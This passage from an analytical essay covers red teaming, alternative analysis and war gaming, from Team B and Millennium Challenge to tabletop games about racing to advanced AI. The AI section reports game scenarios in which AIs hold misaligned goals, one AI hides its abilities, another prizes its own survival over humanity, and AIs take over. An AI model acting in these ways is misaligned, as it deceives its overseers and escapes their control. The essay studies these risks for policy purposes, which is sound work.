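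Someone then leaked the findings, and The New York Times ran the story on 26 December 1976, less than a month before Jimmy Carter became president. Carter had promised to pursue an arms treaty and cut the defence budget, so opponents of Team B saw an attempt to limit his options. Kissinger called it an effort to sabotage the treaty. The Senate committee never established who leaked the findings, but it found that the press had printed a garbled and one-sided version.

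Pipes complained that the critics attacked his team's motives and never asked whether it was right. He had a point, because even the Senate committee declined to judge which side's estimates were correct. Senator Malcolm Wallop objected that nobody can judge an estimate's quality without asking how accurate it is.

### How Team B's claims held up

Later events, and Soviet documents that became available after the Cold War, allow the comparison Wallop wanted. Garthoff concludes that almost all of Team B's criticisms of the official estimate were wrong, and that its specific corrections always made the danger look greater.

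| Team B's view in 1976 | What happened |
|---|---|
| The Soviet Union would have about 500 Backfire medium bombers by early 1984 | It had 235 |
| It would field a mobile system for shooting down missiles | It did not |
| It might turn its SS-20 medium-range missiles into intercontinental ones | It converted none |
| Its military build-up would continue at a growing pace | Its leaders had just slowed their spending, and did not speed it up again for nine years |
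| Within ten years its leaders might expect enough superiority to challenge vital Western interests directly | Ten years later Mikhail Gorbachev was pressing for disarmament |

The bomber forecast was partly an error of timing. The Los Angeles Times (1993) contrasted it with the 235 aircraft the Soviet Union had in 1984, but The Space Review reports that the Soviet Union eventually built almost 500. A government planning its defences for 1984 can still waste a great deal of money preparing for bombers that arrive years later.

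Team B also noted that the agencies had found no sign of a Soviet method for detecting submarines by means other than sound, and it treated this absence as ominous. That inference can be reasonable if the adversary is good at hiding things. But analysts who treat both evidence of a threat and the lack of it as signs of danger have no way to discover that they are mistaken.

The history of the missile accuracy estimate is more troubling, because one of the two well-behaved teams worked on that question. Accuracy mattered because a warhead has to land very close to an underground silo to destroy the missile inside. Analysts measure it by the distance from the target within which half of the warheads fall, so a smaller number means a more accurate missile. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, compares the American figures with Soviet records for the missiles the Soviet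 Union began deploying in the mid-1970s:

| Source of the figure | Half of warheads fall within |
|---|---|
| American estimate before the B Team challenge | 470 metres |
| American estimates after 1976 | about 400 metres |
| Soviet records | 650 to 700 metres |

The official estimate was already too alarming, and the revision made it even less accurate. Podvig connects the change with Team B's challenge, but Garthoff thinks new evidence explains why later estimates appear to reflect Team B's criticisms. If Podvig is right, a polite exchange between experts on a technical question made the estimate worse. When the Senate committee called that exchange constructive, it was judging how the two sides worked together.

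American analysts then also overrated the accuracy of the next Soviet missiles. These estimates supported the fear of a "window of vulnerability", a period in which the Soviet Union could destroy most of America's land-based missiles in a first strike. According to Podvig, the window never existed. By 1991 the Soviet force had barely reached the capability that American intelligence had credited it with ten years earlier.

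Soviet intentions are harder to establish. Podvig finds that the missile programme of the 1970s concentrated on surviving an attack and striking back. In interviews described in the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, nearly all the former officials said they had believed the United States was preparing a first strike. People who helped to build an arsenal have an interest in remembering it as defensive, but Podvig's documents also suggest that it was. Fear, along with the momentum of the Soviet arms industry, may largely explain the buildup that looked in Washington like preparation for attack.

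Garthoff suggests that Bush needed a more imaginative "Team C". Such a team might have asked what the Soviet build-up would look like if Soviet leaders were frightened and short of money. Neither team in 1976 was asked to make that case, and an exercise with two teams can easily lead people to assume that one of them is right or that the truth lies somewhere in between.

Team B's influence is difficult to measure. Garthoff thinks its direct effect on the estimates was small, though it encouraged like-minded officers in Air Force intelligence and made some of the CIA's wording more cautious. Pipes claims more influence, but he also says that his team mainly expressed doubts already spreading among experts. Team B was one of several groups that promoted fear of a supposed window of vulnerability, and this fear helped to justify new American weapons, including the MX missile. A challenge mechanism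 can add to the pressure for an arms race as well as restrain it.

Team B still has admirers. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) reprints parts of its report and argues that some of the faults Team B identified still distort American assessments, including rivalry between agencies and the habit of looking at each Soviet weapons programme in isolation. These criticisms of how analysts worked may be sound, even though Team B's own forecasts turned out badly.

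### The Red Cell and the duty to consider alternatives

The CIA gained a lasting unit for unconventional analysis only after another surprise attack. On 13 September 2001, two days after the attacks on New York and Washington, the agency's director, George Tenet, ordered the creation of a "red cell", which was at work within days. Its brief went beyond playing the enemy, the role its name suggests. It wrote short papers on any subject, to provoke thought rather than give an authoritative assessment. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which serves the military, appointed its own devil's advocate.

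The Red Cell was small, stood outside the main analytical offices and chose its subjects selectively. In this it resembled the kind of unit that Colby's managers had objected to least. Its papers did not compete with the official estimate, which left its writers free to speculate but also made their work easy to set aside. In the week before the United States invaded Iraq in March 2003, the unit produced two papers on the possibility that Saddam Hussein would go into exile, which he did not do.

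The Red Cell was already a year old when American agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq had chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. Having such a unit evidently does not ensure that anyone overturns the judgement on which a war depends. Even an original paper about exile assumes that there is a crisis to resolve.

Congress and several commissions wanted alternative analysis to have a more dependable basis than a director's personal support. The 9/11 Commission recommended "routinizing, even bureaucratizing, the exercise of imagination". The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 created a director of national intelligence to oversee all the agencies and made the office responsible for alternative analysis, which the law called "red team analysis". In 2007 the director issued analytic standards, the fourth of which calls for alternative analysis "where appropriate".

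Those two words leave much to the judgment of the people whose work is in question. A manager who is sure of a conclusion may sincerely think alternatives are inappropriate, and overconfident managers will think so most often. Wilson's 1975 proposal at least specified when a critic was needed.

In 2005 the commission that examined the Iraq failure went further, asking for formal contrarian groups "licensed to be troublesome". It warned against groups that only took a harder line, as Team B had done. By then the agencies were also teaching structured analytic techniques, step-by-step methods meant to make reasoning explicit and counter bias. These include devil's advocacy and the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which analysts list several explanations and check each piece of evidence against all of them.

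A 2009 government manual includes a technique called Team A/Team B. Richards Heuer, who helped develop many of the methods, thought the name was unfortunate. He wrote that it brought to mind "predictable failure" for people old enough to remember 1976.

### Whether bin Laden was at Abbottabad

In the spring of 2011 President Barack Obama had to decide whether to attack a house in Pakistan, and his evidence included a red team's estimate. Two brothers had once carried messages for Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda. According to the Panetta Institute's *The Former Head of the CIA on Managing the Hunt*, CIA officers followed them to a fortress-like villa in Abbottabad, and the agency's director heard about it in August 2010. Nobody had identified bin Laden there. A raid on the wrong house would have risked American lives and relations with Pakistan.

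*Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2015) reports that officials' estimates of the chance that Osama bin Laden was in the Abbottabad compound ranged from 30 or 40 percent to 95 percent. Accounts disagree about the source of the lowest figure. Friedman told WUSF (2014) that it came from a CIA red team whose members were meant to be sceptical. The journalist Bob Woodward, quoted by the blog emptywheel (2011), attributed a figure of about 40 percent to Michael Leiter, the head of the National Counterterrorism Center, and put several of the other assessments at between 60 and 80 percent.

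Obama did not find the spread helpful. He later said that he had been getting "probabilities that disguised uncertainty", a remark John Kay quotes in *The Point Of Probabilities*. Friedman and Zeckhauser think he settled on odds of about 50–50. Kay disagrees and reads the remark as rejecting that kind of precision.

Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a decision-maker can always condense a range of probabilities into a single figure. If four advisers see the same evidence and give estimates of 40, 60, 80 and 95 percent, a president who trusts them equally can use the average, about 69 percent. They also think statements of confidence are most useful when they show how far the figure might move if new information arrived. The president has a reason to wait, if waiting is safe, when another month of surveillance could move the estimate from 69 percent to 20 or 95, but not when the estimate is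 unlikely to change.

The red team's estimate is harder to average with the others. If its members were deliberately sceptical, their 40 percent reflected both their reading of the evidence and the role they had been given. A president who knew that the team's estimates were usually 20 points too low could adjust this one to 60 percent, but without a record of past estimates, the president could only guess how much to add. Red teams might be more useful to a leader if they listed the weak points in the evidence and separately gave the probability they privately believed.

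The spread in the estimates may also have mattered less than it seemed. As a simplification, let *p* be the chance that bin Laden is in the house, *B* the benefit of a raid if he is, and *H* the harm from a raid if he is not. The raid is worthwhile on average when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *H*/(*B* + *H*). If the benefit is three times the harm, the threshold is 25 percent, and every estimate Obama heard was above it. If the benefit and harm are equal, the threshold is 50 percent, and the raid is worthwhile on the other estimates but not on the red team's. Advisers who disagree about a probability should therefore first work out whether the disagreement affects the choice.

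Obama ordered the raid, and American forces found bin Laden in the house and killed him. In a later paper, Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that this success does not prove that the risk was reasonable. A single outcome also cannot establish whether 40 or 95 percent was the better estimate, since bin Laden could easily have been there even if the chance was only 40 percent. Friedman and Zeckhauser add that, by most published accounts, Obama was more pessimistic than his advisers about the chance that bin Laden was there. The red team may have contributed to his doubts or merely agreed with them.

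### Do the techniques make analysis more accurate?

American agencies adopted these techniques largely because the techniques seemed sensible. In *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Artner, Girven and Bruce (2016) found that the agencies did not systematically evaluate the techniques, even as their use increased. A small pilot study compared intelligence publications that used the techniques with others that did not. Those that used them covered a broader range of possible outcomes and implications, though some did not make their key assumptions or logic clear.

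That is evidence of more objections and alternatives, much like the longer lists people produce in a premortem. The pilot did not establish whether the broader papers were correct more often. Artner and colleagues recommended larger reviews, interviews with analysts and readers, and controlled experiments under realistic conditions.

Even a legal requirement does not guarantee that analysts use the techniques. In a survey of 80 analysts at one American agency, one in three said they never used them. Analysts who had received training or thought the techniques were valuable were more likely to use them. Comparing papers that used a technique with papers that did not could therefore mislead, because analysts who choose to use one may be more careful in other ways.

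Very few tests have measured accuracy. In one, researchers gave a probability problem with a known answer to analysts who had just learned the analysis of competing hypotheses and to colleagues who had not. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate. The researchers then adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 percent and averaged them across several analysts, which reduced the error by more than half.

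This was a single exercise with artificial data and newly trained people, and real estimates seldom come with neat figures. It still suggests that agencies could gain from combining independent judgements as well as from adding steps to each analyst's reasoning. Combining judgements in this way requires analysts to state probabilities, which contrarian papers often omit.

Some techniques may do harm, both by making cautious analysts more cautious and by breaking a judgement into many small steps, which gives people more opportunities to be inconsistent. War on the Rocks' *Why Tradecraft Will Not Save Intelligence Analysis* adds that generic methods cannot replace knowledge of how a foreign political system works or of how a report reached the analyst's desk. A team that knew little about Egypt could have filled in a table of competing hypotheses in October 1973 and still misjudged what Sadat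 was willing to risk.

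## War games that test a plan, from Vietnam to AI races

In a war game, opponents choose their own moves, umpires judge the results, and everyone has to continue from the resulting position. Planners have to respond to reactions they did not write, and may discover a few moves later what was wrong with their first one. A devil's advocate can predict in a written critique how an enemy will react to a plan, but the planners can reject the prediction, and the argument usually ends there. If Israel's generals had played a war game in the summer of 1973, someone would have had to play Sadat, and that player might have decided that a short advance across the canal was worth the risk. The generals would then have had to respond to that advance.

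The result of a war game depends heavily on its umpires. They may apply fixed rules, using tables, dice or a computer model, or rely on their own judgement, known as free adjudication. Fixed rules work badly for moves the designers never imagined. Umpires using free adjudication can handle such moves, but a player who dislikes the result can blame them.

By the 1960s the American government was using games to evaluate equipment, test tactics and plans, and train executives and military staffs (U.S. Naval Institute, 1966). Testing a plan can conflict with training people, because a training exercise has to keep going after the plan has failed.

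### The Sigma games on Vietnam

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, had a Joint War Games Agency. Between 1962 and 1967 it ran the Sigma games, which explored what might happen if the United States became more deeply involved in Southeast Asia. According to War on the Rocks, the players included McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser, General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force. They wanted to know whether bombing could defeat the Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas in South Vietnam, and whether the United States could limit its losses and keep the war from escalating.

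One of the 1964 games, held from 6 to 9 April, tested America's proposed strategies for an escalating conflict. The Hoover Institution's archive entry for the *Sigma I-64 Final Report* records three teams of about 15 people each, drawn from the government, the military and the intelligence agencies. The teams made two moves, and the umpires used free adjudication. A second game followed in September.

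The games gave little support for any of these hopes. The enemy had sanctuaries in North Vietnam, Cambodia and Laos, could fight on meagre supplies, and avoided American strength while attacking weak points. The United States also limited its own use of force. Together these conditions pointed to a long war with little chance of success. One game ended after five years of simulated fighting, with 500,000 American troops committed to South Vietnam.

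In March 1965 the United States began a sustained bombing campaign against North Vietnam and landed Marines at Da Nang. By the end of 1968 it had more than half a million troops in South Vietnam. The Hoover Institution points out that the games had even predicted the dates of the bombing campaign and the Da Nang landing. This is less impressive because the players included people who would help make those decisions. The games also correctly predicted that North Vietnam would keep fighting under the bombs, which was harder to foresee.

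Historians at the Hoover Institution have found little evidence that these warnings influenced policy, and still ask whether officials overlooked, dismissed or concealed them. The warnings were fairly easy to dismiss because the games used free adjudication, in which umpires decide the outcome by what they think is plausible. At least one senior official thought the conclusion too harsh, and nobody could prove him wrong.

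Officials could also interpret the result in different ways. Those who favoured heavier bombing, as LeMay did, could blame the defeat in the game on American limits on the war and argue for removing them. Others could accept that the war would go badly and still prefer it to losing South Vietnam at once. The games tested a plan for fighting, but leaders who gave up that plan would still have needed another. A game that also played out a negotiated withdrawal would have given them an alternative to compare it with.

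President Lyndon Johnson did not play. He could get only a summary of whatever Bundy and the generals learned from watching their moves fail, along with much other advice. George Ball, the under secretary of state, argued against the war in person, but he did not stop it either.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

In the summer of 2002 the American military held its most elaborate war game to date. It cost $250 million over two years, according to an Army Times report reprinted in Fabius Maximus' *Recommended reading* (2008). For three weeks, 13,500 people fought a mock war at 17 simulation sites and nine training grounds. The game was supposed to test new ideas about how the armed services could fight together, but the Defense Department's leaders had already publicly committed to them. On 18 July General William Kernan, who ran the exercise, called it "the key to military transformation".

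Paul Van Riper, the retired Marine general who had introduced Miller to the premortem, commanded the enemy forces, Red. He described the experience in a memo of 12 August, since declassified as the National Security Archive's *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge* (2002). Van Riper hid his plans from the former ambassador who was playing Red's supreme leader. He suspected the leader was hiding things from him too, and found out afterwards that he was right. A written critique of the American plan would probably have treated Red as a single mind, but having two people play different roles made Red more like a real government, without anyone having to write that into the scenario.

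OODA Loop's *Preparing to Fail* recounts that Van Riper's Red force struck the American side, Blue, first and hit 16 of its ships early in the game. The organisers then put the ships back in play and started again. By Van Riper's account, they also stopped him from using his own tactics and certain weapons, and made him reveal where some of his units were. They told Red not to shoot at some of the approaching aircraft.

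An online history, *Millennium Challenge*, collects the arguments that followed:

- General Peter Pace, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, defended the restart. If Blue had died on the first day, its forces would have sat idle for the other 13, and the military would have lost 13 days of experiments.
- Vice Admiral Marty Mayer, who directed the exercise, said Van Riper had been constrained in some parts and free in others.
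- Van Riper compared the organisers' attitude to Vietnam, and to a belief that the American military "could not and would not be defeated".
- The command's own report said that play was eventually "constrained to the point where the end state was scripted".

Pace had a good argument for refloating the ships. Thousands of people had come to practise, and one lesson about a surprise attack was a poor return on $250 million. The organisers also had reason to try again because Red's early success depended partly on how the simulation handled missiles and ships' defences. But Pace's argument doesn't justify controlling how Red fought after the restart. The exercise could still train staffs and try out equipment, but because its ending was fixed in advance, a Blue victory could no longer show that the new ideas would beat an enemy who was free to respond.

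The organisers could have avoided much of the trouble by recording the first result as a finding, then announcing which later parts were free play and which were practice. Even the constrained version produced some evidence. According to Task & Purpose's *The lost lesson of Millennium Challenge 2002*, Blue still could not achieve all its goals against Van Riper's irregular tactics. Van Riper later called on the command to explain publicly how the experiment had affected one of the concepts it was meant to test, "effects-based operations", a way of planning around the effects an attack should have on the enemy. An organisation that runs a game on its own favourite idea should expect that question, and could agree beforehand to answer it.

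### Games about racing to advanced AI

Since 2018, researchers have developed several games about the competition to build advanced AI, which are much smaller than Millennium Challenge. A full-scale war game can last more than a week and take a year to plan, while a tabletop exercise is a simpler game that takes a few hours and can often be run by one facilitator (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025, *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*). The main AI series are all tabletop exercises.

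| Series | Typical session | Number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | Four teams, between four and five hours | 43 from September 2020 to July 2024 |
| RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises | About 13 players, two hours | 52 in the year to October 2025 |
| AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise | 8 to 14 players, four hours | More than 30 |

The RAND figures come from Rich Girven, who counts nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of play. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now puts its total in the hundreds. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work at least as well as people.

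Academics based mainly in Cambridge and Oxford developed **Intelligence Rising**. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) reports trials of early versions at over 30 events, each with 3 to 70 participants, before the 43 games in the table. Usually, two teams play governments, such as the United States and China, and two play technology companies. On each turn, a team divides its research effort among technologies on a fixed tree, where basic advances unlock later applications, and chooses up to two policy actions. All teams commit to their choices before they know what the others have chosen.

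These rules tend to favour racing. A team that wants to slow down has to do so without knowing whether its rivals will, and it has to fit any policy of restraint, along with everything else it wants to do, into two actions. The facilitator also decides many of the downsides of racing. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a Paris session with 12 players, who were former officials, academics and AI researchers. When the American team blocked all exports of chips to China, the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which makes the most advanced chips. That ruling may well have been sensible, but it was the moderator's opinion, and the rest of the game followed from it.

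Teams in the 43 games repeatedly reached international agreements and then had trouble keeping them. Cyber operations mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could change a game's direction. No team delayed deploying a system for safety reasons, according to an earlier version of the study (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024). The researchers conclude that AI races are destabilising and that cooperation between countries is crucial for avoiding catastrophe.

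The evidence is what the game's three senior facilitators, who had also helped to design it, recalled in structured interviews. One of the game's stated aims is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, and it begins with conditions that resemble a race. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) went too far in reporting that the project "validates growing alarm" about runaway competition. The games show that people who start in a race under these rules tend to keep racing. This is still useful, because it suggests that players who have just heard about the dangers do not slow down on their own.

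In most of the exercises RAND has described, players act as senior advisers to the American president. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of a scenario about a race to AGI. Players first learn that the Chinese Communist Party has launched a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company asks for government support and says it has already reached AGI. The players discuss options from their staffs and recommend a response.

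Players who thought falling behind China was a greater danger than AI's threat to humanity wanted to speed up American AI work or obstruct China's. Those more concerned about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China. Players who expected the first country with AGI to gain a lasting advantage also favoured more aggressive action, even if it meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

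The scenario creates strong pressure to race and little penalty for doing so. China's moves are scripted, so it cannot respond if the US accelerates, and the session ends with a recommendation, so nobody finds out whether the faster programme loses control of its AI. As a test of a plan, this is closer to a structured discussion than to the Sigma games. But it did show that before advisers could agree, they would have to settle whether being first would bring a lasting advantage and whether anyone could verify the claims about how close each side was.

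RAND's other scenarios mostly concern crisis management. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run four times with a simulated committee of the National Security Council. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), which describes a biological scenario, players wanted better early warning of outbreaks and closer monitoring of how dangerous capabilities spread. The latest report, *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, November 2026), covers 26 games on economic disruption. It lists the preparations that players thought the government would need if public trust, the economy and technical control of AI were all at risk of collapse.

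AI companies have begun to hold exercises of this kind too. *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster* (Wilkins, 2026) relays an October report that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic had worked through responses to huge cyberattacks carried out with their products, and to a political revolt after a catastrophe their models had caused. OpenAI said it holds preparedness exercises on a range of scenarios and does not treat any of them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. The companies evidently consider a disaster possible enough to rehearse. But a game that starts with the disaster tests the response to it, and executives could do well in it without asking whether they should have been racing to develop AI.

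The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and quickly becomes superhuman. The group's tabletop exercise, described on its *About Us* page, begins in April 2027 of that scenario, when an American company has built an AI that programs better than any human and China has stolen a copy. Past players include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as congressional staff and journalists.

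In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes playing the AI. Other players took the roles of the American president and the White House chief of staff, and one represented the whole community of AI safety researchers. Each half-hour round stood for a few months, and the AI grew more capable at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*. Dice determined the AI's values, and Adler's roll produced one that was not evil but would put its own survival ahead of humanity's good.

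The dice make racing dangerous, since a team that builds superintelligence early may find that its AI has hostile or indifferent goals. The frequency of disasters therefore depends partly on the odds the designers chose. If two-thirds of the possible rolls produce such goals, about two-thirds of the games will begin with a hostile or indifferent AI, whatever the players believe about their own safety work.

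Most games end with superintelligence. The AI follows human intentions in some games but not others, and governments sometimes cede power to the leading company without noticing. Every game includes cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few include a third world war.

### Finding a path and estimating its odds

A game can show that a sequence of events is possible, at least in that each step made sense to the player who took it. The AI Futures games have produced several sequences that a planner might not have thought of. In one, misaligned AIs, meaning AIs with goals their developers did not intend, refused to build more powerful successors because they doubted they could control them. In another, the AI wanted a safe transition and hid its abilities to help bring one about. The Western players noticed it holding back and took this as a sign of hostility. A safety plan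 that treats hidden abilities as proof of bad intentions would have to account for that case.

War games are useful for challenging the safe-race belief, which holds that one can compete to build advanced AI first and still avoid catastrophe. If a game ends badly, critics can ask supporters of racing which step would not happen in reality and what evidence they have for that. Supporters may have a good answer, but a list of eight moves made by people like themselves is much harder to dismiss than a general warning that racing is dangerous.

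But the number of games that end badly is a poor guide to the chance of catastrophe, because a few games can easily miss a disaster. If a disaster would occur in one run out of ten, the chance that it never appears in six runs, the number RAND held of its moonshot scenario, is about 53 percent (0.9⁶). With thirty runs, that chance falls to about 4 percent.

With more runs, researchers can at least estimate how players behave. Suppose the 43 games of Intelligence Rising were independent and no team in any of them delayed deployment over safety. If such delays happened in more than about 7 percent of games of this kind, the chance of seeing none would be less than 5 percent. This limit is fairly tight, but it applies only to games with the same rules and similar players. It does not carry over to the boards of real companies, which have lawyers, customers and regulators, and much more at stake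 than the players do.

Changing a single assumption can reverse the outcome. One person played two variants of the AI Futures game. In the first, the American government was much more worried about AI and more competent than the designers expect it to be. It led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the second, China was the more worried and competent government, and the AIs won easily. The United States had more computing power, so in the first variant it could credibly threaten to win the race if talks failed, which gave China reason to accept almost any deal. In the second, China had little to offer an American government that was not afraid of AI.

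This would be an "alternative conditions" game in Bartels's classification of policy games, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise. Such games are designed to show how decisions change with circumstances. The comparison suggests that a pause may depend heavily on which country wants it, but does not establish this, because each variant was run only once and the group's director thought the Chinese side could have played more boldly.

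Designers also bring their own views to the games. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a plan for delaying superintelligence until 2040, which Axios' *First look* (2026) summarised as a call to slow everything down. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* cites tabletop exercises. *AI 2027* also drew on more than a dozen exercises, and the current game starts from that scenario and uses its forecast of how fast AI improves. So when the games and the scenario agree, they should not count as independent evidence.

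The players are unlikely to correct for this, because they volunteer, and people who volunteer to imagine an AI catastrophe probably take the danger more seriously than colleagues who decline. In the Sigma games, by contrast, many of the players belonged to the government whose plan was being tested, which makes the plan's failure there stronger evidence against it. A government body that wanted a fair test of its AI policy could let supporters of racing set the rules, including the speed of AI progress and the odds that safety measures work. Those supporters would then have little reason to blame the game's design if their plan still failed.

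Using AI models as players would make it inexpensive to run a war game thousands of times. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that no such game should inform policy until someone has made an auditable case that it is safe to rely on. One danger is that the model's words determine both what a player attempts and what happens next, so the model's tendencies can push a crisis towards escalation without anyone choosing it. Matlin also warns of a failure of strategic imagination. Thousands of runs would give a precise estimate of how often the model and the rules produce a catastrophe, but that is not the probability of a catastrophe in the real world. For now, Matlin would use these games to find weaknesses in AI systems that advise decision-makers.

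### Whether players change their minds

None of the three series has published a measurement of how its games changed players' beliefs. In *Intelligence Rising*, CSER, the Cambridge research centre that helped develop the game, says that participants fill in surveys before and after playing and promises publications based on them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also describe this evaluation as forthcoming. So far, their only published evidence of such changes is the facilitators' impression that the games make people more aware of how uncertain AI's future is.

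The AI Futures Project says its exercise has helped its own staff and many participants think about AGI. Adler announced his change of mind in the title of his article, but he was hardly a sceptic before the game. He already thought that nobody knew how to make AI reliably behave as intended.

A proper study would not be difficult. Researchers could ask officials or company staff for the probability that a race ends in catastrophe, then randomly assign half of them to play the game and the rest to read a briefing on the same scenario. They would ask everyone again a few months later. The briefing group is needed because players may be reacting to information they could have read in an hour. Four hours of watching a rogue AI win can make a catastrophe feel likely, just as a scripted victory in 2002 could make a military concept feel sound, so even a large and lasting change would not show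 that the players' beliefs had become more accurate.

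## How much an objection should move a leader, and why it often does not

How much weight a leader should give an objection depends largely on how often the critic objects when nothing is wrong. No review office is known to have published a record of this, so the example below uses invented figures.

### What a warning is worth

Suppose that a surprise attack has a 2 percent chance of happening. A reviewer studies the evidence and either warns or stays silent. When an attack is coming, the reviewer warns 80 percent of the time. When none is coming, the reviewer still warns 20 percent of the time. Over 1,000 such cases, the results would look like this:

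| | Attack coming | No attack coming | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer warns | 16 | 196 | 212 |
| Reviewer stays silent | 4 | 784 | 788 |

Only 16 of the 212 warnings come before an attack, so a warning raises the chance of an attack from 2 percent to about 7.5 percent. If the reviewer gives no warning, the chance falls to about 0.5 percent. The effect of a warning is quicker to calculate with odds. A 2 percent chance is odds of 1 to 49, and the reviewer is four times as likely to warn when an attack is coming as when one is not, so a warning makes the odds 4 to 49, or about 7.5 percent.

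A reviewer who always dissents would warn in all 1,000 cases, and an attack would follow in 20. The warning leaves the chance of an attack at 2 percent, because the leader already knew that the reviewer would object. The leader can learn something new only from the content of the argument.

A leader can test each piece of evidence in an objection by asking how much more often it would appear before an attack than at other times. The Soviet Union flew out the families of its diplomats the day before the 1973 war. It would rarely have done that if it expected peace, so the evacuation deserved attention even if the critic pointing to it objected to everything.

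Two reviewers who work separately from different evidence are worth much more than one. If both warn, the odds become 16 to 49, a probability of about 25 percent. A reviewer who repeats an argument adds very little, so the four warnings that the head of Israel's Review Department gave in September 2023 should have counted as roughly one.

### Acting on something unlikely

A precaution is worth taking when the probability of an attack is greater than the precaution's cost divided by the loss it would avert if the attack came. If calling up the reserves costs 5 units and would avert a loss of 100, the threshold is 5 percent. This is another form of the rule for the Abbottabad raid, with a cost that the government pays whether or not the danger is real.

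The call-up isn't worthwhile if the chance of an attack is 2 percent, but it is at 7.5 percent, even though more than nine times in ten no attack will follow. If the call-up cost 10 units instead, the leader could accept the warning completely and still be right not to order the call-up. A cheaper step might then make sense, such as the extra tanks that Dayan sent to the Golan Heights in 1973.

The next table compares three policies over the same 1,000 cases, with a call-up that costs 5 units and averts a loss of 100.

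| Policy | Times the policy matches what happens | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Never call up the reserves | 980 | 2,000 |
| Call them up when the reviewer warns | 800 | 1,460 |
| Always call them up | 20 | 5,000 |

Someone who never warned would be right 98 percent of the time but would be useless. The reviewer is wrong 200 times, mostly by raising false alarms, but reduces total losses by more than a quarter compared with doing nothing. Counting right and wrong calls is therefore a poor way to judge a review office, because it treats a needless call-up and an unexpected invasion as equally bad.

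The political scientist Tyler Jost, in ChinaTalk's *CCP Wartime Decisionmaking*, recommends judging an office by its pattern of successes and failures over time. One dramatic success or failure is a poor basis for judgment, just as the success at Abbottabad could not prove that the raid was a reasonable risk.

An office that warns of surprise attacks can learn its false-alarm rate within a few years, but it may see only one real attack in a generation, so nobody can say with much confidence whether it catches 80 percent of attacks or 30 percent. Reviewers could build a record by giving probabilities for more common events, such as border clashes or missile tests, though skill at predicting clashes may not carry over to wars. It is also uncertain how much harm precautions might do. Calling up troops can frighten the other side into attacking first, and repeated false alarms can make commanders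 slower to respond.

The same arithmetic applies when a critic objects to a leader's own plan. Suppose the critic objects to 70 percent of the plans that would fail and 30 percent of those that would succeed.

| Leader's confidence in the plan before the objection | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|
| 60 percent | 39 percent |
| 80 percent | 63 percent |
| 98 percent | 95 percent |

All three leaders have reasoned correctly from the same objection, but the one who began at 98 percent has hardly moved, which will look like stubbornness to the critic. An objection therefore has the least effect on the most overconfident leaders, unless it undermines the reason for their confidence. An objection also leaves the decision unchanged if the leader would have gone ahead at any figure above 30 percent.

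### Kennedy's two Cuban crises

In April 1961, three months after John F. Kennedy became president, about 1,400 Cuban exiles trained by the CIA landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro. Castro's forces defeated them within three days and captured most of them.

The CIA officers who had planned the Bay of Pigs landing were also the main judges of whether it would work, and they kept the agency's analysts out of it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff gave an early version of the plan a "fair chance" of success. The general who led their review said years later that he had meant odds of about three to one against, but the assessment Kennedy saw did not include those odds.

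Senator William Fulbright spoke against the plan at a meeting on 4 April. Chester Bowles, the second-ranking official in the State Department, gave the secretary of state a memo opposing it. Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on the White House staff, argued against it in memos to President Kennedy but said little in the meetings, and later reproached himself for his near silence. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, told Schlesinger that the president had made up his mind and that everyone should now help him.

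These objections mostly concerned whether the invasion was wise, and they left two misunderstandings about how it would work largely unexamined. Kennedy believed that the exiles could escape into the mountains if the landing failed, but the planners had moved the landing to a beach about 80 miles from those mountains, across swamps. The planners expected Kennedy to send in American forces rather than let the exiles lose, although he had ruled this out. A critic who asked both Kennedy and the planners what they would do the day after a failed landing would probably have found that their answers conflicted.

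In October 1962 American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. At first Kennedy and most of his advisers leaned towards bombing them. He kept the discovery secret for six days while a group of officials, later known as ExComm, argued about what to do. This time he changed the procedure:

- He brought in people from outside his usual circle, including Llewellyn Thompson, who had recently returned from serving as ambassador in Moscow.
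- He stayed away from some of the meetings so that people would speak more freely.
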